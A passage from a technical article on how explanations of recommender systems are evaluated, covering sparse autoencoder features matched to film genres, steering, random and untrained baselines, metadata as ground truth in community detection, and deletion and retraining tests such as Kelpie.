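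Many features had a recognisable meaning that was not a genre, so they score low when matched against genres. One responded to Japanese anime but little to other animation. In the 100 samples that activated it most strongly, 63% of the activation fell on animated films and 58% on films originally in Japanese. Another responded to the Star Wars series (69% of the activation), and two more responded almost exclusively to Episode I (97%) and Episode IV (98%) respectively. Others responded to films from the 1980s, films from around 2004 and 2005, and films in languages other than English.

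Directors and actors matched features even better than genres did. The best feature's correlation averaged 0.52 across the 20 most frequent directors and 0.51 across the 20 most frequent actors. Features for single famous films may explain part of this. If most viewings of a director's or actor's work come from two or three blockbusters, that person will correlate well with a feature for one of those films, even if the model has learned nothing about their work in general.

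### The best of 2,048 features and the best of 64 neurons

In the comparison between 0.44 and 0.20, the autoencoder has 32 times as many chances to match each genre. A rough calculation shows how much the extra chances could raise its score.

Suppose the 64 neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any direction in their space then has a correlation with a genre of R cos θ, where R is the correlation of the best direction and θ is the angle between the two directions. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the genre labels to look for the direction that best predicts them. Its mean correlation was 0.7, which serves as an estimate of R.

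In 64 dimensions, the cosine between the best direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125. The largest of 64 such cosines averages about 0.29, and the largest of 2,048 about 0.41. Multiplying by 0.7 gives expected correlations of 0.20 for the best of 64 random directions and 0.29 for the best of 2,048.

The 0.20 matches the measured figure for the neurons, which suggests they do no better than random directions. The 0.29 suggests that a large enough set of random directions would close more than a third of the gap between the neurons and the autoencoder. The autoencoder still scores higher, at 0.44, but its lead is smaller than the published comparison implies. Real neurons are correlated and ReLU changes the features' values, so only an experiment could give the actual figure.

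The effect of dictionary size (the number of learned features) also supports the autoencoder. If the features were random directions, the expected correlation would keep rising with their number, from about 0.24 for 256 to 0.32 for 8,192. Klenitskiy and colleagues instead found that the mean correlation was stable for dictionaries larger than 256. The fairest comparison with the 64 neurons would use the smallest dictionary they trained, which had 64 features, but they compared the neurons only with the 2,048-feature dictionary.

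More features don't always help. On Music4All, a dataset of listening histories, the best neuron correlated with pop much more strongly than the best feature did. Pop accounts for 45% of the listening there, and Klenitskiy and colleagues found that the features covered only parts of the genre.

Genre also influenced the choice of settings. Klenitskiy and colleagues picked the first layer because it had slightly better interpretability scores, which are the genre comparisons. The λ they chose also gave the highest mean genre correlation of the values they tried. Training never used the labels, but using them to help choose which autoencoder to report is a mild form of leakage. The effect is probably small, since other layers gave similar results. Choosing the settings on half of the genres and reporting results on the other half would remove most of the problem.

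### Naming a feature from its top items

Klenitskiy and colleagues started from a genre and looked for a matching feature, whereas Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) started from the features in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*. They trained two recommenders on MovieLens-1M, which has about a million ratings. One used matrix factorization (MF), and the other used neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which feeds the embeddings of the user and the film through a small network. Both represented each film with 20 numbers, which an autoencoder converted into only 22 features.

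Arviv and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that compares the recommender's predicted scores before and after reconstruction. Because a small error in an embedding can change a ranking, this term penalises errors by how much they change the predictions.

GPT-4.5 then examined the items that activated each feature most and named the feature if it found a consistent theme. Arviv and colleagues used the genre labels to compute the purity of each named feature. They do not compare purity with how common each genre is, so the table adds each genre's share of viewings from Klenitskiy and colleagues. These shares are only a rough guide to each genre's share of the catalogue, because they come from the larger MovieLens-20M and count viewings, whereas purity counts films.

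| Genre | Approximate share | MF, top 10 | MF, top 50 | NCF, top 10 | NCF, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Animation | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Children's | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sci-Fi | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Crime | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Comedy | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Drama | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

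Comparing each feature's purity with its genre's share changes the ranking. Animation has the lowest top-50 purity of the MF features, at 0.48, but that is almost six times its share. Drama's 0.98 is only about twice its share, and that ratio could not be much higher because purity cannot exceed 1.

The number of features also affects how high a purity chance alone can produce. If each of the 22 features picked 50 films at random and the one with the most dramas were named Drama, its purity would average about 0.60. The NCF drama feature, at 0.65, is barely better. For Horror, the best of 22 random sets would have a purity of about 0.14, so chance can't explain values of 0.96 and 1.00.

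Another problem is that the purity scores reuse the top items from which GPT-4.5 chose the names. About one in eight random sets of ten films contains at least seven dramas. Two or three of 22 meaningless features would therefore look like drama features, and a purity of 0.7 or more on the same ten films would seem to confirm that label. The table also leaves out features without a consistent theme. It lists 16 concepts for the 22 MF features, including eras such as "90's Comedy" and a feature for popular films.

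Purity further down the list is a better test if GPT-4.5 saw only the first few items, but Arviv and colleagues do not specify how many it saw. For artists in the Last.FM data, the purity of the NCF country feature falls from 1.00 in the top ten to 0.40 in the top 50. The purity of the metal feature is still 0.82 in the top 50.

In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to name each feature from five cases that activated it strongly. Given only the name, the language model then predicted whether the feature was active in ten other cases, five with strong activation and five with none. A name passed if at least eight of the ten predictions were right.

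If each case were decided by a coin toss, about 5% of names would pass. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the method to SASRec, a recommender similar to GPTRec, trained on Amazon grocery reviews. Of 1,004 distinct names for autoencoder features, 157 passed, or 16%, well above chance. The original neurons passed at the same rate (10 of 64), so the autoencoder produced many more usable names only because it had many more features. For LightGCN, a recommender that works on the network of users and items, the rate rose from 3% for neurons to 13% for autoencoder features.

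Wang and colleagues also report a baseline: across all concepts, a concept applied to SASRec's top recommendation on MovieLens in an average of only 4.3% of cases. The share was much larger when the matching feature was active. Three recommendation experts rated how well 100 names fitted the items, and their ratings averaged 3.89 out of 4. But those names had all scored above 0.8 in the automatic test, and the experts saw no deliberately wrong names for comparison.

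In all this work, the recommender has no access to the metadata, but the language model that names its features either has access to it or learned about the items in training, so the genres are not fully held out from the explanation. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) choose the concept first, so they don't have to name features afterwards. They created one group of artificial users who had interacted only with the most popular tenth of items and another who had interacted only with the least popular tenth, then looked for the features whose activation differed most between the groups. Researchers could do the same for genres, for example with artificial users who watch only horror, but they would still need to allow for the number of features searched.

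### Raising a feature to change the recommendations

A feature's correlation with genre shows what the feature responds to, but not whether the recommender's output depends on it. Steering tests that dependence by setting a feature to a chosen value, rebuilding the 64 neurons from the altered features, and running the rest of the recommender on the result.

Klenitskiy and colleagues varied the best feature for each of Action, Children, Fantasy, Sci-Fi and Western. As they raised each feature, its genre's share of the top ten recommendations rose steadily, from almost nothing at large negative values to a very high share at large positive ones. For one user who mostly got action films and thrillers, setting the Sci-Fi feature to 5 produced a list made up entirely of science fiction, much of it also action or thriller. The shares of related genres rose and fell together, and raising the Children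 feature reduced the share of dramas, thrillers and crime films. An arbitrary disturbance of the neurons would be unlikely to produce such specific effects.

The strongest interventions go beyond the model's normal operation. Features are never negative in ordinary use, and a value of 5 for Sci-Fi is higher than most values in the data. For values between −2 and 2, accuracy usually fell by less than 10%.

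Steering can also show that a label is wrong. In BERT4Rec, another transformer recommender, raising the feature most correlated with Western mainly increased the share of war films. Klenitskiy and colleagues concluded that the feature stood for War and that the autoencoder had found no meaningful feature for Western. The low correlation of 0.16 was a sign that the label might be wrong, but the sensitivity of 0.52 and the AUC of 0.64 were no worse than for several genres where steering worked or seemed plausible.

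Better agreement with genre labels does not necessarily bring better control. The linear probe had a mean correlation of 0.7 with the labels, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder, but steering along the probe's directions worked about equally well. The probe did similarly for Sci-Fi, Action and Fantasy, better for Children and worse for Western.

*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) matched features in two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, to tags that MovieLens users had written, such as "quentin tarantino" and "studio ghibli". By one measure, MultVAE's features were more selective, with each tag's activation concentrated on fewer of them. But when the researchers raised the feature most representative of a tag, steering worked for ELSA and failed completely for MultVAE, because many tags led to the same features. Choosing the feature most unique to each tag helped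 MultVAE somewhat, but it still did worse than ELSA.

The smallest effect comes from fashion data. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a matrix factorization model on Amazon Fashion and rewrote its 20-number item embeddings as 50 features. Claude Opus 4.5 named the features from the metadata of their top items. Many names were as broad as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which fits almost any fashion item, but six features seemed to represent women's products.

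| Change to the six features | Women's share of recommendations | Men's share |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% |
| None | 53% | 31% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% |

The changes go in the expected direction, but one percentage point is about 25 of the 2,500 recommendations in the test (50 for each of 50 users). Alfasi and colleagues describe this as causal validation of a gender axis. They found that larger multipliers had larger effects, and that suppressing the features made bras and lingerie less common. But the test lacks a comparison with six other features, so it cannot show whether these six affect the women's share more than an arbitrary set would.

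For matrix factorization, simple arithmetic determines what steering does. Raising feature j of an item by δ adds δw_j to the item's embedding, where w_j is the feature's arrow. The item's score for a user with embedding p_u therefore changes by

δ (w_j · p_u)

If the arrow for a metal feature points towards metal fans, any artist will climb in their recommendations once δ is large enough. Arviv and colleagues showed this with Bob Dylan, who entered the top 30 for listeners to metal, electronic music and contemporary pop when the researchers raised the feature for each genre. This confirms that the arrows point towards the right listeners. The result is less surprising than it looks, though, because the model could hardly recommend metal albums to metal fans unless the albums' embeddings pointed that way.

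Steering shows that a feature can change recommendations, but not that it was responsible for a particular one. When GPTRec recommends a horror film, about a hundred features are active, and the horror feature may have contributed little or nothing.

### Random features and untrained models

Two studies of language models compared autoencoders with deliberately uninformative alternatives. They raise doubts about the usual evidence, including evidence from interventions.

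Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept part of the autoencoder random and trained the rest. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

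To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. The random baseline scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. They also tested causal editing, which measures whether changing features can alter one fact (such as the country Paris is in) without altering others (such as the language its people speak). The baseline scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

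These close results come from the soft-frozen version, whose arrows could still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows an arrow to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. By comparison, two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely frozen arrows scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. The completely frozen versions still did much better than one would expect if the scores measured only what the features had learned.

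One of the tests closely resembles the search for the best genre feature. It picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as a positive review, from texts without it. At one sparsity level, the version with frozen arrows and the full autoencoder both had an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of features, because some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

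A recommender has far fewer features than a language model, but random directions cover its smaller space more densely. Of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given target has an expected cosine of about 0.09 with it. For 2,048 directions in 64 dimensions, the expected cosine is 0.41. By this rough measure, random features would be a stronger baseline for recommenders than for language models.

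Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder, much as the model randomization test does for similar-example explanations. They trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. However, features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from the trained models became more abstract in later layers.

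No equivalent baseline for recommenders has turned up, either with random features or with an untrained model. Klenitskiy et al. and Wang et al. compare their features with the original neurons, and Arviv et al. report purity without a chance level. The missing baselines would take little compute, since these recommenders are tiny compared with language models. For GPTRec, it would mean freezing 2,048 random feature directions, training the rest of the autoencoder, and searching again for the feature that best matches each genre. A mean correlation near 0.44 would show that the search finds genre features even when the autoencoder hasn't learned good directions.

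An untrained recommender would probably score lower on genre matching than an untrained language model does on interpretability. A language model's feature can look meaningful even if it responds to only one word, because the word has a meaning. A recommender's feature that responds to only one film could be named after that film, but it would miss nearly all the other films in the genre. The untrained recommender might still score above zero, because even an untrained transformer mixes in information about the user's earlier films, and people who watch one horror film often watch others.

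Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn substantially different features, and a feature that looks interpretable need not recur (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged five runs when they compared settings, because the mean genre correlation varied between runs. They do not report whether the anime or Star Wars features reappeared in each run.

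## When the metadata is not independent or not the right standard

The genre check works only if the model isn't given genre as an input but its training data reflects genre indirectly. Kang and colleagues withheld the genre file from their model, but the ratings still reflect genre because people choose films partly by genre. If the ratings didn't reflect it, the model could learn nothing about genre, and no explanation method could match genres better than chance.

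The labels therefore don't have to be statistically independent of the interactions. Genre information is part of the pattern the model should learn if it reaches the model through people's choices, and leakage if it gets there any other way.

Metadata withheld from a model can still be hard to separate from its training data. Suppose a streaming service displays its films in rows sorted by genre. Customers will watch several films from one row partly because the films are side by side, so the viewing records will match the catalogue's genre labels more closely than the customers' tastes do.

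### How genre enters three different tests

In the MovieLens test of ExplaiNE, genre could enter only through the ratings.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation via Interpretable Feature Mapping and Evaluation of Explainability*, built genres into the explanation itself. Their method, AMCF, starts with an ordinary recommender, such as matrix factorization. It gives each genre k a vector ψ_k of its own and approximates a film's embedding u as a weighted sum of these vectors:

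u ≈ Σ a_k ψ_k

This step takes the film's genre list as input. Errors in the approximation do not change u, so the film embeddings still depend only on the ratings. Pan and colleagues estimate how much a user likes horror by feeding the horror vector to the recommender as if it were a film.

They had no record of users' true genre preferences to compare with these estimates, so they calculated a "surrogate ground truth". From each rating, they subtracted the score predicted from the user's and the film's averages, then summed the differences across the user's films in each genre. If Ana rated a horror film 0.3 above its predicted score and a horror comedy 0.1 below, her preference would be 0.2 for horror and −0.1 for comedy.

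On the MovieLens version with 100,000 ratings, AMCF's top three genres included the user's favourite by this standard 50% of the time, compared with 17% for random guesses. A linear regression that predicts each user's ratings from genres alone did better, at 63%, although its rating predictions were less accurate (a typical error of 1.02 stars, against 0.91 for AMCF).

This is less surprising because Pan and colleagues calculated their standard from ratings and genres. Anyone with the same data could apply the formula and score 100% without a recommender. The results show that AMCF summarises users' ratings by genre much better than guessing does, but not that genre determines what the recommender predicts.

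A third possibility is that the model's inputs contain information about genre even without genre labels. Meehan and Pauwels (2026), in *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, built a recommender for tracks that nobody has played yet. It learned to turn each track's audio and lyrics into a sparse embedding using users' listening histories, without genre labels. But metalcore and bossa nova sound different, so the audio already contains much of what the labels describe.

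For each feature of the embedding, Meehan and Pauwels found the most strongly associated genre among the 100 most frequent labels. On average, a track that activated the feature was about 14 times as likely as chance to belong to that genre.

Part of this figure comes from choosing the best of 100 genres. Each track activated 8 of 2,048 features in this analysis, so the average feature was active on about 137 of some 35,000 tracks. If all genres were equally common, 137 random tracks would include one or two from a typical genre but about five from the best-represented one. That alone would give a figure between three and four, and unequal genre sizes would raise it.

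Fourteen is well above this level, so the features appear to follow genre. But the genre information could have come from the audio and lyrics even if listeners ignored genre. Repeating the analysis on the original audio and lyrics data would show how much the listening histories added.

### Leakage through the choice of method

Labels can also influence a result after training, or before anyone has chosen a method. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, describe how this happens in community detection, which divides a network's nodes into groups using only the links. Researchers usually test new algorithms on a few small networks with known labels, and in the process they implicitly adjust their assumptions and settings until the groups match the labels.

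The earlier checks also had leakage. The co-authorship network already contained the triangles that a paper's author list produces, and Klenitskiy and colleagues chose their autoencoder's settings partly by its genre scores. The simplest protection is to choose the method and its settings before looking at the labels, or to use one dataset for development and another for the final test.

### Broad, missing and overlapping genres

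Labels the model never saw can still be a poor standard. Meehan and Pauwels note that genre labels in real catalogues are often missing or of poor quality, particularly for new items. The table shows how different labels would change the Jaccard similarity of some films in Kang and colleagues' examples. The last row adds a hypothetical animated children's film that is not a musical.

| Films compared | Change to the labels | Original score | New score |
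|---|---|---|---|
| Batman and Batman Forever | Batman loses Drama | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Batman and Batman Forever | Batman loses Crime | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Batman and Batman Forever | Batman loses all its labels | 0.60 | 0 |
| Batman and Supercop | One broad label replaces Crime and Thriller | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dumbo and the invented film | One label replaces Animation and Children's | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A missing label can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the other film has that label. A film with no labels scores 0 against every labelled film. Pan and colleagues coded films without genre information as belonging to none of the genres, which treats unknown genres as absent.

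Broad labels can hide differences, as when a crime film and a thriller count as the same kind of film. When labels overlap, the same similarity is counted twice. For example, two children's cartoons match on both Animation and Children's.

Comparing the explanations with random films from the same history removes some of these effects. Labels that are missing at random will weaken a real match but shouldn't create a false one. Systematic gaps are more dangerous because they can create a false match. Suppose famous films have more complete labels than obscure ones, and an explanation method tends to choose famous films. Its choices could then match better than random ones only because they have fewer missing labels.

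Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, warns that tests against a known answer are very sensitive to the choice of similarity measure. Genre scores have the same problem. Batman Forever has a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to Batman, while a film labelled only Action has 0.25. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared labels by the length of the shorter list, gives 0.75 and 1, so the Action film ranks higher.

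Meehan and Pauwels avoided multiple labels by keeping only the least common genre for each track. A track labeled both rock and screamo would count as screamo. This makes the labels more specific, but a feature that responds to rock in general then matches the rock label only on tracks with no rarer label.

### Two good ways to divide a karate club

Accurate and complete labels can still describe something other than what the model learned. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, make this argument about community detection, where researchers often treat labels such as political affiliation as the correct groups. If an algorithm's groups don't match the labels, Peel and colleagues see four possible reasons:

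1. The labels are irrelevant to the structure of the network.
2. The groups and the labels capture different aspects of the structure.
3. The network has no groups, or too few links to reveal them.
4. The algorithm performed poorly.

Errors in the data can cause a mismatch between an algorithm's output and the metadata, though most studies assume that the algorithm is at fault. For example, a widely used network of American college football teams links teams that played each other in 2000, but the labels that came with it give each team's conference in 2001.

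Peel and colleagues' main example is the karate club, whose members split into two factions after a dispute. These factions are usually treated as the correct division. Peel and colleagues scored many two-group divisions of the members using a stochastic blockmodel, which assumes that the probability of a link between two people depends only on their groups. Two kinds of division fitted well, one separating the factions and the other separating leaders from followers. The second fitted better.

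A variant of the model that accounts for each person's number of links produces a division closer to the factions, so it is the better model when judged by the faction labels. But if the only available labels had identified the club's four officers, the original model might have looked better, even though the friendships would have been the same.

The labels can also be misleading for individuals. One member had more ties to the president's group but joined the instructor's, because changing clubs would have meant starting again as a novice two weeks before his black belt exam. Most algorithms place him with the president. That placement counts as a mistake against the labels, but it describes his friendships correctly.

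Peel and colleagues also proved that the links alone are not enough to identify the true groups. Let T be the true groups and g the process that creates links from them, so that the network is G = g(T). Different combinations of g and T can produce the same network, so T has no unique solution given only G.

For example, suppose A, B, C and D form a ring, with the links A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The groups could be {A, C} and {B, D}, with links only between groups. They could also be {A, B} and {C, D}, with one link inside each group and two between them. It is impossible to tell from the ring alone which groups produced it.

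Peel and colleagues also prove that all algorithms are equally accurate when averaged over every possible community detection problem. They acknowledge that one algorithm can still be better for a particular kind of network.

### Testing whether labels fit the network

Peel and colleagues still consider labels useful, and they developed two methods for investigating a mismatch. One, the blockmodel entropy significance test, checks whether the labels are related to the network at all.

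1. Sort the nodes into groups by label.
2. For each group and each pair of groups, calculate the share of possible links that exist.
3. Calculate the entropy, which is the number of bits needed to record the network for someone who already knows the groups and these shares. A lower entropy means that the labels describe the network better.
4. Shuffle the labels among the nodes many times and recalculate the entropy. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an entropy at least as low as that of the real labels.

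In the ring, labels that group A with C and B with D give an entropy of zero, because every pair from different groups is linked and no pair from the same group is. Labels that group A with B and C with D give an entropy of 4 bits, one for each of the four pairs between the groups, because half of those pairs are linked.

Peel and colleagues tried the test on the friendships between lawyers at a firm. Four of the five attributes they tested had p-values below 0.04. The fifth, the law school each lawyer had attended, had a p-value of 0.13. They also tested nine networks of genes from the malaria parasite. The genome each gene came from had a p-value above 0.05 in eight of the networks and 0.02 in the ninth, which is unremarkable among nine tests.

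The test can pick up weak relationships. On artificial networks, it could detect relevant labels even when the groups were too faint for any algorithm to find from the links alone.

The second method, neoSBM, tests whether the labels and the best-fitting groups reflect the same structure. Every node starts in the group given by its label, and moving to a different group carries a penalty. As the penalty falls, more nodes move, until the groups are the ones that fit best. If the fit improves steadily along the way, the labels and the best-fitting groups are probably related versions of one pattern. If the fit stays level and then jumps, the nodes have moved from one good division to a quite different one, as they would between the karate club's two divisions.

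In the lawyers' friendship network, the fit improved without levelling off when the nodes started from their law school labels, but levelled off at an intermediate division when they started from their office labels. Peel and colleagues conclude that law school is more closely associated with the network's overall structure. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier entropy test, in which law school was the only attribute without a significant relationship to the friendships. Labels unrelated to the network might also lead to the best division without levelling off, because they don't start near any other good division. So it seems safer to use neoSBM only on labels that have passed the entropy test.

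### Large networks often don't match their labels

Hric and colleagues had already found that mismatches are common. They compared the groups found by 11 community detection algorithms with the labelled groups in many networks. For each labelled group, they found the detected group with the highest Jaccard similarity in membership. Recall is the average of these similarities. Precision is the same calculation starting from each detected group. The table shows the results for Louvain, a popular algorithm.

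| Network | Labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial benchmark | Groups built into the network | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| College football | Conferences | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Karate club | Factions | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| DBLP co-authors | Publication venues | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Flickr | Groups that users joined | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Orkut | Groups that users joined | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Researchers usually test their algorithms on the artificial benchmark and the small networks, so some of the advantage of these networks may come from the implicit tuning that Hric and colleagues describe. Recall also depends on how many groups an algorithm detects. One algorithm often had the highest recall because it found many more groups than the others, which gave each label more chances of a match, but its precision was very low.

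Poor optimisation doesn't seem to explain the mismatches. Hric and colleagues calculated modularity, which measures how much denser the links within groups are than expected by chance, for a network of the internet's structure with countries as labels. The countries scored 0.38 and Louvain's best division scored 0.52, so the algorithm had succeeded at its own task of finding tightly linked groups.

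If the groups of co-authors detected in DBLP match publication venues so poorly, an explanation of a suggested collaborator could reflect a real pattern of collaboration and still fail to match a broad research area.

### What a low score could mean for an explanation

Peel and colleagues did not discuss explanations of recommendations, so applying their four reasons to such explanations is an inference. The main difference is that there is a model between the data and the explanation, so information about genre can be lost from the data to the model or from the model to the explanation.

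| Possible reason | Example | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant labels | People don't choose films by genre, or the model didn't learn that they do | Shuffle the genre lists among films of similar popularity and check whether neighbours in the embedding share fewer genres |
| Another real pattern | The model learned release dates or the age of each film's audience | Score the same explanations against other labels |
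| No pattern | The model had too few ratings to learn anything beyond popularity | Check whether it predicts hidden viewings better than popularity does |
| A bad explanation | The method picks films that had little influence on the recommendation | Measure how the recommendation changes without those films |

It is hard to decide whether the explanation or the model is responsible for a poor result, a difficulty Akhavan Rahnama calls the "blame problem". He argues that an explanation has to be true to the model, even if the model learned something different from the process that generated the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) also distinguish the features responsible for the correct answer from the features that influence the model's prediction. Genre is at best a partial account of why people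 watch films, so as a standard it is closer to the features responsible for the correct answer than to those that influence the prediction.

The same difficulty arises with graph neural networks, which make predictions from the structure of a network. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, note that several patterns in the data may lead to the right prediction, and a model may use only one of them or something else.

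The new releases that explained *The Replacement Killers* and the autoencoder features for anime and *Star Wars* suggest that recommenders learn real patterns other than genre. Varasteh and Burke (2026) provide some broader evidence in *Why didn't more people see it?* They trained a second model to predict how many users would have each item in their top ten recommendations, and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. On MovieLens, the number of films of the same genre in those users' histories had an importance of 0, 0 and 0.1 for three recommenders, while an item's frequency in the histories of similar users had an importance of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2.

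This doesn't show that the recommenders ignored genre. A film's genre might determine which users receive it without affecting how many do. The histories of similar users may also reflect genre, leaving little for the genre measure to add.

Using several kinds of labels would make a low score easier to interpret. *Position* (2026) recommends constructing more than one ground truth for the same problem and comparing the results. For MovieLens, researchers could score the films in ExplaiNE's explanations against genre and release year separately, each with its own random baseline. If the films matched poorly on genre but well on year, that would suggest the model had learned a pattern related to release year instead of genre.

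When a prediction has several valid explanations, Agarwal and colleagues use the highest score. This makes sense for one of their chemical datasets, where either of two chemical groups can explain why a molecule causes mutations. If explanations of film recommendations are scored against both genre and year in this way, the random films must also receive the higher of their two scores. Otherwise the explanations would have two chances to match and the random films only one.

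### Why a match is more informative than a mismatch

Peel and colleagues reject labels as ground truth but accept that a match is informative. If groups and labels correlate, we can reasonably conclude that the labels have something to do with how the links arose. Similarly, if explanations match the labels better than chance in a fair comparison, it is unlikely that the labels are irrelevant, that the model learned no pattern, or that the explanation method is choosing at random.

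A match with the metadata can be strong evidence that an explanation method is sound, even when a mismatch is only weak evidence against it. For example, suppose a sound method matches genre in half of all experiments, because genre is the wrong standard in the other half, and a method that chooses films at random matches it in 5%. A match is then ten times as likely with the sound method as with the random one. A mismatch has a probability of 50% with the sound method and 95% with the random one, so it favours the random method by less than two to one.

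This advantage disappears with leakage, since even a useless method can match genres it received as input. It also shrinks if researchers try many labels. With ten independent sets of labels, the random method would have a 40% chance of at least one match. Peel and colleagues suspect that the published literature on communities has a related selection bias, because researchers have tended to treat mismatches as failures of the algorithm.

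The calculation is also less favourable if the alternative is a method like raw-input distance, which ignores the model but might match the labels as often as a sound method does.

A match can also discourage researchers from looking further. Peel and colleagues describe a network of political blogs that divides neatly into liberal and conservative groups. Many researchers judged a method good if it recovered these two groups, but later analyses found that smaller groups within each side describe the network better. A match on science fiction could also hide that a recommendation depended on a narrower taste, such as a liking for one film series.

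## Testing explanations against the model itself

To find out whether a recommendation depends on one film series, a researcher can remove the series from the user's history and see what the model recommends instead. This deletion test needs no metadata, so it can reveal reasons that nobody has labeled. Model randomization and steering also test explanations against the model, but a deletion test is more direct when the explanation consists of past interactions.

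### Measuring the effect of a removal

Let s(D) be the score that a model trained on the data D gives the recommended film, and let E be the explaining items. The effect of removing them is

Δ(E) = s(D) − s(D without E)

A large Δ(E) means little by itself, because removing any five films from a short history may lower the score. The relevant quantity is Δ(E) minus the average Δ(R), where each R is a random set of the same size from the same history. In a similar comparison, *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* reports that removing a place that an explanation mentioned changed the prediction 1.71 times as much as removing one it didn't.

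Some recommenders take the user's history as input, so a researcher can blank out films and run the finished model again. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared eleven explanation methods in this way, using six recommenders and three datasets. For methods that rank the films in a history, they removed films step by step, as Barkan and colleagues did. With T steps, starting with the most important films, the score is

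POS-P@K = (1/T) Σ_t [1 if the recommended film is still in the top K after step t, otherwise 0]

A low value means the recommendation disappeared quickly. For methods that name a fixed set of films, the measures were whether removing the set pushed the recommended film out of the top K and how many films the set contained. The size matters because a method could nearly always succeed by naming the whole history.

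CNE and similar link predictors use the links only during training, so blanking out the input doesn't work and the researcher has to retrain the model without E. Where both methods are possible, blanking out a film shows only how the trained model responds to a shorter history, while retraining also removes whatever the model learned from that viewing about other films and users.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a user with 100 films has about 75 million possible five-film explanations, so no one can retrain the model for each. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, suggest starting from the trained model and updating it briefly. For matrix factorization, they keep the films' embeddings fixed and recompute the users'. This is a least-squares problem with a single best answer, so it is fast and adds no randomness, but it ignores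 any change that retraining would make to the films' embeddings.

Full retraining adds randomness, because the result depends on the starting values and the order of the data. Suppose a film's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two averages of m runs each then has a standard error of σ√(2/m). For an effect δ to be at least twice its standard error, m must be at least 8σ²/δ². If σ is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the test needs at least 200 runs with the explaining films and 200 without them.

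### Necessary and sufficient facts

Researchers have used retraining most often on knowledge graphs, networks in which every link has a type. A fact such as (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu) consists of two entities and the relation between them, and a link predictor fills in missing facts such as Obama's nationality. *Explaining Link Prediction with Kelpie*, by Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, describes a method that gives two kinds of explanation for such a prediction.

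A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about Obama whose removal, followed by retraining, makes the model predict a nationality other than American. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about him that, when added to other entities such as Édith Piaf before retraining, makes the model predict that they are American too. "President of the USA" might be sufficient by itself but might not be necessary, because the model could still infer Obama's nationality from his birthplace.

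Kelpie searches for these sets without full retraining. It freezes the rest of the model and trains a new embedding for Obama on all his facts, then another on his facts minus a candidate explanation. Comparing two new embeddings helps account for some of the change caused by retraining itself. The fast version of ExplaiNE also changes only one embedding, but it calculates the effect of a tiny change, whereas Kelpie removes whole facts.

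Rossi and colleagues tested the explanations by retraining the full models. For each model and dataset, they took 100 correct predictions, removed the necessary explanations from the training data, and counted how many predictions were no longer correct after retraining. For sufficient explanations, they added the facts to ten random entities per prediction and counted how many of these entities then received the same prediction. The table compares Kelpie with a data-poisoning system, which looks for the single fact whose removal or addition would change a prediction most.

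| Dataset and model | Predictions lost, Kelpie | Predictions lost, data poisoning | Entities converted, Kelpie | Entities converted, data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 54% | 46% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 59% | 34% | 37.7% | 24.5% |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 43% | 29% | 22.5% | 20.2% |
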